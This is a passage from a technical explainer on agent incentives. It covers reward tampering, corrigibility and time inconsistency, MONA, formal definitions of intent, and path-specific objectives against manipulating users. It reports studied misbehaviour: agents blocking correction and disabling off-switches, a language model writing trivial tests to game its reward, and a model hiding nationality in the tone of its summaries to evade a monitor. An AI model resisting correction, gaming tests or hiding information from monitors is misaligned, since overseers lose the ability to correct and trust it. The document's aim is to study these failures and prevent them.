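Designers could isolate or encrypt the reward function, but a sufficiently capable agent might get around most defences. Everitt and Hutter would rather remove its reason for trying. Their method, current-reward-function optimisation, needs *query access*, which means that the agent can look up the reward of any state without having to visit it. This is often feasible because the reward function is usually a computer program, though its inputs have to match the way the agent represents its environment. The agent then chooses each action as follows:

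1. It reads the current settings, $\Theta_t$.
2. For each policy it could follow, it predicts the states that would result.
3. It scores every predicted state with $\Theta_t$, even if the settings would have changed by then.
4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest total, then repeats the procedure at the next step with whatever settings it finds.

The plan to flip the rock setting and push everything in now scores $1 - 3 = -2$, because the agent judges the rocks by the setting in force before the flip. The agent instead delivers only the diamond, which scores 1. In the diagram, the rewards that the agent chooses $A_1$ to maximize now depend on $\Theta_1$ instead of $\Theta_2$, so the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ is gone. The agent would still benefit if $\Theta_1$ were different, but it cannot affect $\Theta_1$, which comes before $A_1$. The computer scientist Jürgen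 Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2007 for agents that can rewrite any part of their own code.

Planning ahead does not by itself prevent reward tampering. Many planning agents learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received. If such an agent steps on the rock tile a few times by accident, it learns that rocks bring reward afterwards, and its best plans may then start with a visit to the tile.

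Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the method in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a version of the grid where the agent can push a word to change which objects earn reward. The grid had more rocks than diamonds, and a standard agent quickly learned to push the word and collect rocks, whereas the current-reward agent kept collecting diamonds. The standard agent earned more reward but was much worse at the task. This current-reward agent learned one value function for rocks and another for diamonds, rather than simulating plans, and maximised whichever one matched the current settings. It could therefore switch to collecting rocks if it pushed the word by accident.

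### Foreseeing a correction or ignoring it

The second step of the procedure doesn't specify what the agent should assume about its own later actions when it predicts future states. Those actions will follow the settings in force at the time. If someone changes the rock setting from +1 to −1 halfway through, the agent will carry rocks to the goal area and then carry them out again. Everitt and Hutter call this *time inconsistency*, or TI.

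A *TI-considering* agent takes such reversals into account. It works backwards from the last step, finding the best action at each step for every setting it might have by then. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though it will pursue the current settings for the rest of its run. (Some versions of the paper call the two agents TI-aware and TI-unaware.)

To see how the agents respond to correction, suppose the designers mistakenly start both settings at +1 and plan to change the rock setting to −1 halfway through. The agent can block the change, but this takes as long as delivering one rock. The table shows how each agent scores its options under the current settings.

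| | Block the correction | Allow the correction |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering agent | 3 (diamond and two rocks) | 1 (diamond only, since it will later remove the rocks) |
| TI-ignoring agent | 3 (diamond and two rocks) | 4 (diamond and three rocks) |

The TI-considering agent blocks the correction, and the user gets $1 - 2 = -1$. The TI-ignoring agent allows the correction, although its forecast of 4 is wrong. After the designers change the setting, the agent removes the rocks and the user gets 1.

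The path behind the first agent's choice is

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3,$$

where $R^1_3$ is the reward at time 3 according to the settings at time 1. The agent's present action affects its later settings, which affect its later action, which affects how many rocks end up in the goal area.

This path also exists in reality for the TI-ignoring agent, but it is missing from the diagram of the agent's beliefs, because the agent believes it will also choose $A_2$ to maximise reward according to $\Theta_1$. Information about $\Theta_2$ is useless for that purpose, so the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ can be deleted, which leaves no path from $\Theta_2$ to the rewards that the agent chooses $A_1$ to maximise. The agent has no incentive to block the correction because it plans with a false model of its own future.

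The result needs two assumptions about the arrows. First, the settings must not affect the next state directly. This fails if other agents can read the reward function and use it to decide whether to make a contract with its owner. Second, the reward must depend only on the rest of the state, such as where the objects are, and not on later settings. If the designers reward the agent for keeping the settings unchanged, the incentive returns.

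An agent may resist correction even if it has no incentive to switch to an easier reward function. The TI-considering agent would never change a setting to make rocks valuable, because it judges the result by its current settings, but it would resist people's attempts to correct a setting they got wrong. Whether an agent with no tampering incentive can still resist correction depends on the definition of tampering. Everitt and Hutter use "tampering incentive" for any incentive to control a variable on a path from the agent's action to its reward, except an incentive merely to obtain better information. This includes an incentive to keep the variable as it is, so an agent with no tampering incentive on its reward function gains nothing by blocking a correction. In the narrower, everyday sense, tampering means changing something, so an agent with no incentive to tamper could still gain by blocking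 a correction. The graphical criterion cannot distinguish the two senses, because the arrows are the same whether the agent gains by changing a setting or by preserving it.

### Tolerating correction and assisting it

Everitt and Hutter call a system *weakly corrigible* if it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A *strongly corrigible* system also has incentives to maintain the user's ability to make updates, for example by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to. They adapted these conditions from the four-part list by Soares and colleagues, leaving out the requirement not to manipulate or deceive, which they think fits more naturally under reward tampering.

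The TI-ignoring agent is weakly corrigible but may not be strongly corrigible. Suppose it can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop, and the user wants a million diamonds but would be worse off with more. Even if the agent predicts that the user will try to change its reward function after the millionth diamond, it will start the process because its current reward function values every diamond. The user will still be free to correct the agent, but doing so won't stop the process.

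The same indifference exposes the agent to accidents. Suppose the original settings, which reward diamonds and penalise rocks, are in place and the shortest route to the diamond crosses the rock tile. The TI-ignoring agent takes that route because it expects to deliver the diamond and score 1. Crossing the tile changes the rock setting to +1, so the agent then pushes everything into the goal area and the user gets −2. The standard agent produced the same result by tampering, but here it happens without any incentive to tamper. A TI-considering agent would walk around the tile if it could. A penalty for stepping on the tile would also prevent the accident, but whether designers can specify such penalties reliably in more complicated environments is an open question.

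| Agent | Rewrites the reward function to earn more | Resists correction | Guards against accidental changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | if it would lower reward | if they would lower reward |
| TI-considering | no | yes | yes |
| TI-ignoring | no | no | no |

Neither of the last two agents distinguishes a designer's correction from an accident. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent can generally combine self-preservation with corrigibility only if it can recognise which changes come from its user. They also note that designers can choose separately, for different parts of an agent, whether it takes future changes into account. For instance, it could ignore changes to its reward function but take into account changes to its beliefs.

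Some common learning algorithms build in one of these choices without anyone intending it. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, while SARSA uses the action that actually comes next. If a human sometimes overrides the agent, a programmer can have SARSA learn either from the overriding action or from the one the agent had chosen. In gridworld tests described in a progress report by Everitt and colleagues, SARSA agents tried to disable their off-switch when they learned from the overriding actions, but not when they learned from their own choices. Q-learning agents did not try to disable it either. Agents trained with evolutionary methods, which judge whole policies by their results, tried both to disable the switch and to hide what their policy would do. Utility indifference is a more deliberate attempt to make an agent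 neutral about being corrected, by compensating it for whatever it would lose.

### Tampering with human feedback

Designers often cannot write down the right reward function in advance. In *online reward modelling*, the user gives feedback while the agent is running, and a reward model turns the feedback so far into a reward function. This lets the user discourage reward gaming as soon as they notice it, but it also lets the agent influence its reward function. The agent's action affects the state of the world, which affects the user's feedback, which affects the reward function and so the reward.

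In the feedback version of the grid, the user's true settings are randomly +1 or −1. The agent can consult an expert, who reports them correctly, or a fool, who reports +1 for both. A naive reward model treats either report as correct. With one diamond and three rocks, the agent always earns 4 after consulting the fool. After consulting the expert, it earns 4, 3, 1 or 0, depending on what the user wants, for an average of 2. A standard agent therefore consults the fool. The user then gets 0 on average, compared with 2 if the agent had consulted the expert.

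Current-reward-function optimisation helps here only in its TI-ignoring form. Everitt and Hutter consider a variant in which the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it their feedback. A TI-considering agent runs from both to keep its current settings. Once one of them catches it, it runs only from the other.

A TI-ignoring agent neither seeks nor avoids feedback. In the grid, it may wander until it happens to meet someone, usually the expert, who is easier to reach. The remedy therefore depends on correct feedback being significantly more likely than incorrect feedback. It also depends on the reward model always being accurate enough to reject any plan that would take control away from the user, because the agent could otherwise cut off further feedback by accident. One proposal for meeting the second condition is to give the user helper agents, trained earlier in the same way, to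 help them judge the agent's behavior.

**Learning the user's wishes directly.** Another remedy makes the reward depend on the user's true settings, which the agent never observes. It has to infer them from the feedback by Bayes' rule. Feedback no longer has any effect on what the agent is trying to achieve, and matters only as evidence. A Bayesian agent cannot expect to move its own beliefs in a chosen direction, since

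$$E[P(\Theta_* = \theta \mid \text{states and feedback})] = P(\Theta_* = \theta),$$

where $\Theta_*$ stands for the true settings. The agent knows that the fool always reports +1, so it learns nothing from the fool and expects 0 from any object it delivers afterwards. It expects an average of 2 after consulting the expert, so it goes to the expert.

This requires the designers to specify how likely each piece of feedback is, given what the user wants and the state of the world. The agent cannot learn these probabilities from its data because it never sees the true settings. The designers' specification also has to cover every way the agent might corrupt the feedback. If they describe the fool as another expert, the agent expects 2 from consulting either one and may as well choose whichever is closer. After hearing from the fool, it delivers everything, and the user's average falls to 0 again.

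The last remedy is **counterfactual feedback**. The designers choose a safe policy and reward the agent according to the feedback the user *would have given* if the agent had followed it. Suppose the safe policy is to go straight to the expert. The agent can still visit the fool, but it gains nothing from the fool's approval because the visit doesn't change what the expert would have said. It does gain from learning what the expert would have said, and the easiest way to learn that is to ask. This method needs a policy that is actually safe and a model good enough to predict feedback in events that never happened.

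In their progress report, Everitt and colleagues compare the main options for preventing reward tampering. Holding the agent to an earlier reward function raises the problem of time inconsistency and gives the agent no incentive to learn more about what the user wants. Direct learning provides that incentive, but the agent has to infer preferences it can't observe. They expect the better choice to depend on the application.

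### Taking later rewards out of the objective

*MONA* removes a different part of the diagram by replacing later rewards with an overseer's approval. The path that led the TI-considering agent to protect its reward function disappears because it ended in a later reward. Training then gives the agent no incentive to protect its reward function for the sake of later rewards, though the agent could still learn to do so if the overseer approved.

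The paper addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent needs at least two steps to obtain an undeserved reward. It compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct, valid tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. This is close to tampering with the reward function, since the model's first step determines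 how its second is scored, although here the designers had asked it to write the tests.

In the second environment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model kept its penalties below 0.002 out of 1 but scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to hide that information in the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended causally on nationality. The MONA model's performance hardly changed, and its score was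 about the highest possible without that information.

The third environment was a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole gave a reward of 1, each step carried a penalty of 0.01, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. An agent could block the camera with one of the boxes and then push both in, which is a form of input tampering. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

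These results come from small, artificial settings, and the two with language models had only two steps each. They also depend on where the approval comes from. One experiment in the loan environment based approval on the outcome when a frozen copy of the model made the final decision. The model being trained learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, so the hacking returned. Approval has to reflect whether a step looks good to the overseer in advance, because approval based on outcomes restores the deleted path.

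MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognised the expected tests and returned the right answers for them. The method also does not remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the action under review. It may make agents less capable, because they do not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate in advance. The researchers give the example of an AlphaGo move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for present systems, because they think better monitoring is enough.

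## Intent compared with incentive

The control incentives behind reward tampering are features of a decision problem, and they do not explain why a particular agent chose its policy. People who ask whether an agent meant to do something usually want that explanation. Formal definitions of intent address this question by changing the problem and checking whether the agent would still have a reason to make the same choice.

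### Guaranteeing the outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an effect if it would no longer prefer its action once that effect was guaranteed. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which develops their definition, gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway, but he does not intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were already going to be destroyed.

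In a SCIM, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $Z$ a set of variables. The agent intends to influence the variables in $Z$ if

$$E_{\pi}[U] \le \max_{\pi' \in REF(\pi)} E_{\pi'}[U_{Z_{\pi}}]$$

and no smaller set contained in $Z$ satisfies the same inequality. The left-hand side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right-hand side is the best it could expect from another policy if the variables in $Z$ still took the values they have under $\pi$. The reference set, $REF(\pi)$, contains the alternatives that the modeller wants to compare with $\pi$.

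Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain the need for sets with the story of Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. Leaving aside the risk of prison, if Rufus were certain to die either way, staying at home would be as good for Louis as planting the bomb, so he intends to kill Rufus. The same would be true if both deaths were certain, but that set is not minimal, so Sibella's death does not count as intended. Suppose instead that each death is worth 50. If only one death were certain, Louis would get 50 by staying at home and 100 by planting the bomb. He loses his reason to plant it only if both deaths are certain, so he intends both.

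What counts as intended can also depend on the reference set of alternatives. In another of their examples, someone can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. The rescuer values each life at 10, the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1, and saving Tom and Jim also ruins a pair of shoes worth 10.5. Saving George therefore scores 9, and saving Tom and Jim scores 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the rescuer intends to save George but not to protect the shoes, because doing nothing would protect them too. If it includes saving Tom and Jim, the rescuer also intends to protect the shoes, because saving Tom and Jim would score 19 if the shoes were guaranteed to survive.

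### Which outcome the agent intends, and what it causes

An agent can intend to influence a variable without intending the value that the variable ends up taking. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to influence whether the patient survives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify the intended value as the best one the agent considers possible.

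*The Reasons that Agents Act* gives a counterexample to this step, in which a recommender maximises watch-time and its users occasionally fall asleep with the app running. This is the best possible outcome for the recommender. It cannot make anyone fall asleep, but under the 2018 definition it intends people to "watch" only when they are asleep. The paper's own definition instead fixes each variable in $Z$ only for a chosen set of background values, and these sets must also be minimal. They exclude a user who falls asleep whatever the recommender shows, because guaranteeing that user's watch-time changes nothing.

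The paper then proves that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Halpern's definition of actual causation requires that both events happen and that a different decision would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. The result holds in only one direction, although Carey describes it as an equivalence. For example, Bob's decision is an actual cause of the damage to Alice's car, but he did not intend the damage.

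The paper also derives a corollary that an agent cannot intend an outcome that would have been the same under every policy. This is too strong. Suppose a burglar can either stay at home or cut an alarm's wire and open the door, and gains only if the door is open and the alarm is silent. The alarm is silent either way, but it would ring if somebody else opened the door while the burglar stayed at home. Staying at home becomes as good as the burglary only if the open door and the silent alarm are both guaranteed, so under the paper's definition the burglar intends the silence. That seems right, since he cut the wire to keep the alarm silent. The example does not contradict the theorem itself. With the door held open, the alarm would have rung if the burglar had stayed at home, so his decision is an actual cause of the silence.

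### Adding control and taking it away

The test above starts from a worse policy and gives it an effect of the better one. Carey calls this *additive intent* and introduces a second version, *subtractive intent*, which starts from the better policy and takes the effect away. Let $\pi^*$ be the chosen policy and $\pi'$ one with a lower expected utility. The agent intends to influence $W$ if $W$ belongs to a minimal set $Z$ for which

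$$\text{additive:}\quad E_{\pi'}[U_{Z_{\pi^*}}] \ge E_{\pi^*}[U],$$

$$\text{subtractive:}\quad E_{\pi^*}[U_{Z_{\pi'}}] \le E_{\pi'}[U].$$

In the first case, the worse policy $\pi'$ does as well as the chosen policy $\pi^*$ when it is given the effect of $\pi^*$ on $Z$. In the second, $\pi^*$ does no better than $\pi'$ when it has only the effect of $\pi'$ on $Z$.

The feed with political and apolitical posts passes both tests. If users held the opinions that political posts produce, apolitical posts would average 8 clicks, more than the 7 that political posts get. If users held the opinions that apolitical posts produce, political posts would average 4 clicks, fewer than the 5 that apolitical posts get. So a system with accurate beliefs intends, in both senses, to influence opinion.

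The burglar's intent to keep the alarm silent is only additive. Shutting the door is enough to make the burglary worthless, so the minimal set for the subtractive test contains the door but not the alarm.

Additive intent and the 2018 definition are equivalent when there is one alternative, but they can differ when there are several, contrary to Carey's statement that they are equivalent. Carey requires the intent to be present in the comparison with every alternative, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask only whether the best alternative would be as good as the chosen action if the intended outcome were guaranteed. Suppose a customer buys a drink and a snack, each worth 1, and could have bought only the drink or only the snack. The purchase adds only the snack compared with buying the drink alone, and only the drink compared with buying the snack alone. Under the 2018 definition the customer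 intends to get both, but under Carey's the customer intends to get neither, because neither intent is present in both comparisons.

Carey also makes explicit that $\pi'$ must be worse than $\pi^*$. If the two are equally good, the empty set satisfies the inequality and nothing counts as intended. The watch-time recommender has two optimal policies. It can show users what they prefer, which it knows from past interactions, or show them addictive content. Compared with worse policies, it intends users to watch, but its choice of addictive content over what they prefer involves no intent.

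### The same graphical criterion, but different models

Intent to influence $W$ and a control incentive on $W$ have the same graphical criterion, which is a directed path from the decision through $W$ to a utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proved this for its own definition of intent, and Carey extended the result to additive and subtractive intent.

The path is necessary because, as with control incentives, fixing $W$ makes no difference to utility without it. Any set that contains $W$ and satisfies one of the inequalities would then still satisfy it with $W$ removed, so the set is not minimal. The path is sufficient because both kinds of intent are present in the copying model used for control incentives. In that model, choosing 0 earns 1 if $W$ is set to 1, and choosing 1 earns 0 if $W$ is set to 0.

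In particular models, however, neither property implies the other, as two small calculations show.

The first example uses the recommender that chooses between a calm post and a stirring one, and assumes that its beliefs are accurate. The recommender has a control incentive on opinion, because the stirring post's click rate would fall from 0.50 to 0.35 if the user's opinion did not shift. Additive intent would require the calm post to do as well as the stirring one once the shift in opinion was guaranteed, but its click rate would then be only 0.40. Subtractive intent would require the stirring post to lose its whole lead without the shift, but its rate of 0.35 would still be above the calm post's 0.30. Adding the click to the set does not help, because guaranteeing the click is enough on its own, so no minimal set contains both the click and the opinion.

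For the second, suppose a clinic's booking system can send a patient a reminder by both email and text, or send nothing. Let $X_1$ be 1 if the email arrives and $X_2$ be 1 if the text arrives, so both copy the decision. The patient turns up if at least one arrives, so $U = \max(X_1, X_2)$. The optimal policy is to send the reminder, which earns 1. There is no control incentive on the email, because the patient would still get the text without it. But if the email were guaranteed, sending nothing would also earn 1, so the system has additive intent to make the email arrive. It also has subtractive intent, because the utility falls to 0 only if both messages are removed, so the minimal set contains both.

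| | Opinion, recommender | Email, booking system |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen policy | 0.50 | 1 |
| Worse policy | 0.30 | 0 |
| Worse policy, with the variable as under the chosen one | 0.40 | 1 |
| Chosen policy, with the variable as under the worse one | 0.35 | 1 |
| Control incentive | yes | no |
| Additive intent | no | yes |
| Subtractive intent | no | yes, together with the text |

The booking system shows a weakness of checking control incentives one variable at a time. If an agent has two ways of achieving the same thing, it may have no incentive to control either one separately. In this case the agent does have an incentive to control the pair, since with neither message the patient would stay at home. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes the related point that the absence of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if another variable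 can act as its proxy.

### Does the recommender really not intend to change opinions?

The stirring post gains 0.20 over the calm one, and 0.15 of that comes through changed opinions. Most people would hesitate to call such an effect unintended. Suppose the post gains $a$ through opinion and $b$ in other ways, and that the two gains add up. The chosen policy then earns $a + b$ more than the alternative. Guaranteeing the opinion change under the alternative adds $a$ to its return, which closes the gap only if $b \le 0$. Removing the effect on opinion leaves the chosen policy ahead by $b$, so intent again requires $b \le 0$. The size of $a$ does not matter, so a recommender that gained 0.199 through opinion and 0.001 directly would not intend to change anyone's mind. The political feed did intend it, because political posts lost a click when opinions stayed the same.

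This verdict is fragile, but it has some merit. The recommender would have chosen the stirring post whether opinions had been certain to shift or certain not to, so the effect on opinion made no difference to its choice between these two posts.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a donor, Alice, who wants to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, but would not donate if she got only one of these. The definition counts all three as intended because each has its own variable. The recommender's second reason, the post's direct appeal, has no variable. We can add one between the post and the click without changing the posts, the users or the click rates. Guaranteeing the appeal alone then gives the calm post 0.35, guaranteeing the opinion alone gives it 0.40, and guaranteeing both gives it 0.50. The definition now counts both as intended, and the subtractive test gives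 the same result.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this kind of sensitivity. In one example, studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but gets her good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job each add 10. Guaranteeing the grades brings the job as well, so the job never belongs to a minimal set and she does not intend to get it. She does intend to get the job if the value of the grades comes from a separate variable, her sense of accomplishment.

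Suppose the recommender could also show a third post that is as appealing as the stirring one but doesn't change opinions. Its click rate would be 0.35, so the stirring post would remain optimal. If the shift in opinions were guaranteed, however, the third post's click rate would rise to 0.50. Under the 2018 definition, this is enough for the recommender to intend the shift, just as adding Tom and Jim's rescue revealed an intent to protect the shoes. An auditor could test for intent by including an option that differs from the chosen one only in the suspected effect.

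**Choosing the circumstances.** The wording in *The Reasons that Agents Act* leaves room for a different answer even in the original model. Imagine twenty equally likely users who match the click rates:

- six click on either post, whatever their opinion;
- one clicks unless the post is calm and the opinion unshifted;
- one clicks on either post, but only if the opinion has shifted;
- two click only if the post is stirring and the opinion has shifted;
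- ten never click.

The calm post gets six clicks and the stirring one gets ten. We can bring the calm post up to ten by guaranteeing the shift in opinion for the second and third kinds of user and the click for the fourth kind. Neither guarantee is enough alone. The definition requires that "no proper subsets" of the variables and their circumstances would be enough. If the circumstances stay as chosen, this set is minimal, so the recommender intends to change the opinions of two users. If we can choose new circumstances for each smaller set, guaranteeing all four extra clicks is enough, and the set no longer needs to include opinion. The first reading is closer to the ordinary idea of intent in this example, but it makes intent much easier to find, since guaranteeing a few clicks can always make up any clicks still missing after the opinion shifts are guaranteed.

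### Intent in criminal law

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) instead bases its definitions on law, because harmful algorithms are likely to reach the courts before legislators have written adequate rules for them.

In law, a person has *direct intent* to bring about what they aim at, even if it is unlikely. An assassin who hits someone from a great distance intended to do so, even if the shot had little chance of success. The aim can also be unpleasant, as when someone goes to the dentist to have a tooth pulled. Direct intent also covers steps that are necessary for the aim. In an English case from 1960, a man tried to expose corruption by bribing a mayor, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official. Direct intent does not clearly settle the recommender's case, because a shift in opinion makes a click more likely but is not necessary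 for one.

*Oblique intent* covers side effects. Somebody who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money may not want to kill the passengers, but knows that they will almost certainly die. Under a 1993 formulation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, a person intends such a result if they know it would ordinarily follow from achieving their purpose. The formulation excludes results that the person is trying to avoid. For example, a father who throws his child from a burning house expects injuries, but his purpose is to save the child from harm.

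The recommender obliquely intends to shift opinions if it knows how its posts work, since the stirring post always has this effect. This holds however much the post gains directly, and whether or not the diagram has a variable for its appeal. Another practical advantage, Ashton points out, is that a court need not identify exactly what the algorithm was aiming at.

Oblique intent would also be present if clicks did not depend on opinion. This makes it more like an impact incentive than a control incentive, although it depends on the agent's beliefs and requires near certainty. Because of that requirement, a harm can be likely and still not count as obliquely intended. Political posts in the feed agitate an extra 60% of users, so agitation is not virtually certain for any one user. Over thousands of users, however, many will almost certainly be agitated. Whether the feed obliquely intends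 agitation therefore depends on whether the question is about one user or the whole population.

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds oblique intent to two existing formal accounts, because a narrow definition of intent can excuse unacceptable outcomes as side effects. For example, in a version of the trolley problem in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, pulling a lever diverts a trolley away from five people and onto a loop, where it hits a man whose body stops it. If the collision and the death are separate variables, then under a narrow definition whoever pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him. Oblique intent also covers the death if it was virtually certain. It is therefore the better test for somebody checking a system for foreseeable harm, but it explains the system's choice poorly because it doesn't distinguish the effects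 that motivated the choice from those that merely came with it.

### Finding intent in a trained model

All these definitions of intent depend on what the agent believes. In a well-known philosophical example, another Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

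Ashton suggests that algorithms might be easier to judge than people in this respect, since investigators can look inside them, but acknowledges that some learn to act well without explicitly predicting any results. Carey is more cautious, because a trained system's knowledge may be spread over millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read it. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to do well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure, but Carey notes that real systems are not that general. Even if they were, the theorem guarantees only that they can predict the effects of interventions, not the cross-world quantities that the tests for intent also use.

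*The Reasons that Agents Act* proposes a behavioural definition to try to avoid the problem. An experimenter guarantees an outcome in the real environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If the agent does and the set of guaranteed outcomes is minimal, the agent *behaviourally intends* those outcomes. This is equivalent to the earlier definition if the agent acts optimally after every possible intervention and abandons its default policy only for a strict gain. Without those assumptions, the definition applies very widely. For example, a thermostat that switches off the heating when somebody else warms the room would count as intending to warm it.

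The behavioural test also gives the same result for the recommender as before. Among users whose opinions have already shifted, the stirring post still gets 0.50 and the calm one 0.40, so the recommender keeps showing the stirring post. An experimenter who guaranteed only the shift in opinion would find no sign of intent.

The paper first applies the test to existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. It still ran to the end of the level when researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. A second agent had trained with coins in many places. It changed its route when the coin moved, which counts as evidence that it intended to get the coin. The researchers did not check every minimal set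 of outcomes, which they considered infeasible.

They then tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4, using example conversations rather than repeated trials, so there are no success rates. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that it had intended the user to get medical attention. In another test, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple" instead.

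The test is harder to apply to a language model because the experimenter guarantees an outcome by telling the model about it, and the message may also change other things. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. A mechanical application of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4, since it stopped helping once the user claimed to know this already.

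The researchers offer two explanations. GPT-4 might not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it might have understood them all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to tell the user how to make the explosive. The two conversations do not show which explanation is right, because that depends on what GPT-4 took the French text to be before the user mentioned C-4.

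## Manipulation of users: path-specific objectives and impact measures

Designers who do not want a recommender to manipulate its users can give it an objective that it cannot advance by changing their opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general way to do this and proves that it removes the control incentive. But the recommender may still change opinions as much as before.

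### Taking changed opinions out of the objective

The method is meant for *delicate* variables. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. To reward a recommender for giving users the right beliefs, the designers would first have to rank beliefs, which may be impossible or unethical.

Leaving the delicate variable out of the reward is not enough. The recommender that chooses between a calm post and a stirring one earns reward only for clicks but still has a control incentive on opinion. A *path-specific objective* also removes this indirect gain:

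1. The designers choose a baseline decision, $\bar d$.
2. They work out what value the delicate variable would take under $\bar d$.
3. They score each possible decision by the utility it would earn if the delicate variable had that baseline value and everything else followed the decision.
4. The agent takes the decision with the highest score.

If opinion is the delicate variable, the agent maximises

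$$E[U_{d,\,O_{\bar d}}],$$

where $O_{\bar d}$ is the opinion the user would have held under the baseline. Carey calls the utility in this case "hypothetical clicks".

The diagram now has two opinion variables, the user's actual opinion and a baseline opinion. The decision still affects the actual opinion, which has no arrow to the hypothetical clicks. Those clicks depend on the baseline opinion, which the decision does not affect. Since no path leads from the decision through either opinion to the utility, no choice of functions could create a control incentive on either one. Intent has the same graphical criterion, so the agent cannot intend to influence either opinion. It still has a control incentive on the hypothetical clicks, which gives it a reason to show people posts they like.

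A comment under *counterfactual control incentives* describes a case where a path-specific objective changes what the agent does. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a user who doesn't click on one leaves. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post 40% of the time, but those who do come to like pandas and click on all the later ones. Five panda posts therefore get $5 \times 0.4 = 2$ clicks on average, against about 0.97 for five cat posts. If opinions about pandas didn't change, the panda posts would get about 0.66, so an agent with the path-specific objective shows cats.

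The path-specific objective would also change the feed with political and apolitical posts. If users held the opinions they would have after seeing apolitical posts, political posts would get 4 clicks and apolitical ones 5, so the feed switches to apolitical posts. In general, with two policies and the worse one as the baseline, it reverses the choice if the better policy would score lower than the baseline without its effect on the delicate variable. Apart from ties, this is the test for subtractive intent on that variable alone.

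The calm-or-stirring recommender did not pass that test. With opinion held unshifted, the stirring post scores 0.35 and the calm post 0.30, so the recommender still shows the stirring post. The new objective removes the control incentive, but the user's opinion still shifts and the actual click rate is still 0.50.

### Side effects and stability

In addition to removing the incentive, Farquhar and colleagues require the delicate variable to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to affect it badly. They compare a variable that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet.

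Opinion in the recommender example is not stable, because the stirring post shifts it every time. Real political beliefs might be more stable, since most people can think for themselves and others try to influence them in many directions. But Farquhar and colleagues also note that the content that interests a user most, given their present views, might happen to radicalise them. Stability is hard to prove and comes in degrees, though one example is enough to show that a variable is unstable.

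A co-author of *Counterfactual control incentives* warned that the danger goes beyond occasional side effects, because when the delicate variable is correlated with utility, the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating that variable on purpose. Suppose our recommender had a hundred posts to choose from, and the posts that shifted opinions most were also the ones that users with unshifted opinions were most likely to click. Under the path-specific objective, the recommender would pick the post with the largest effect on opinion, as a deliberate manipulator might.

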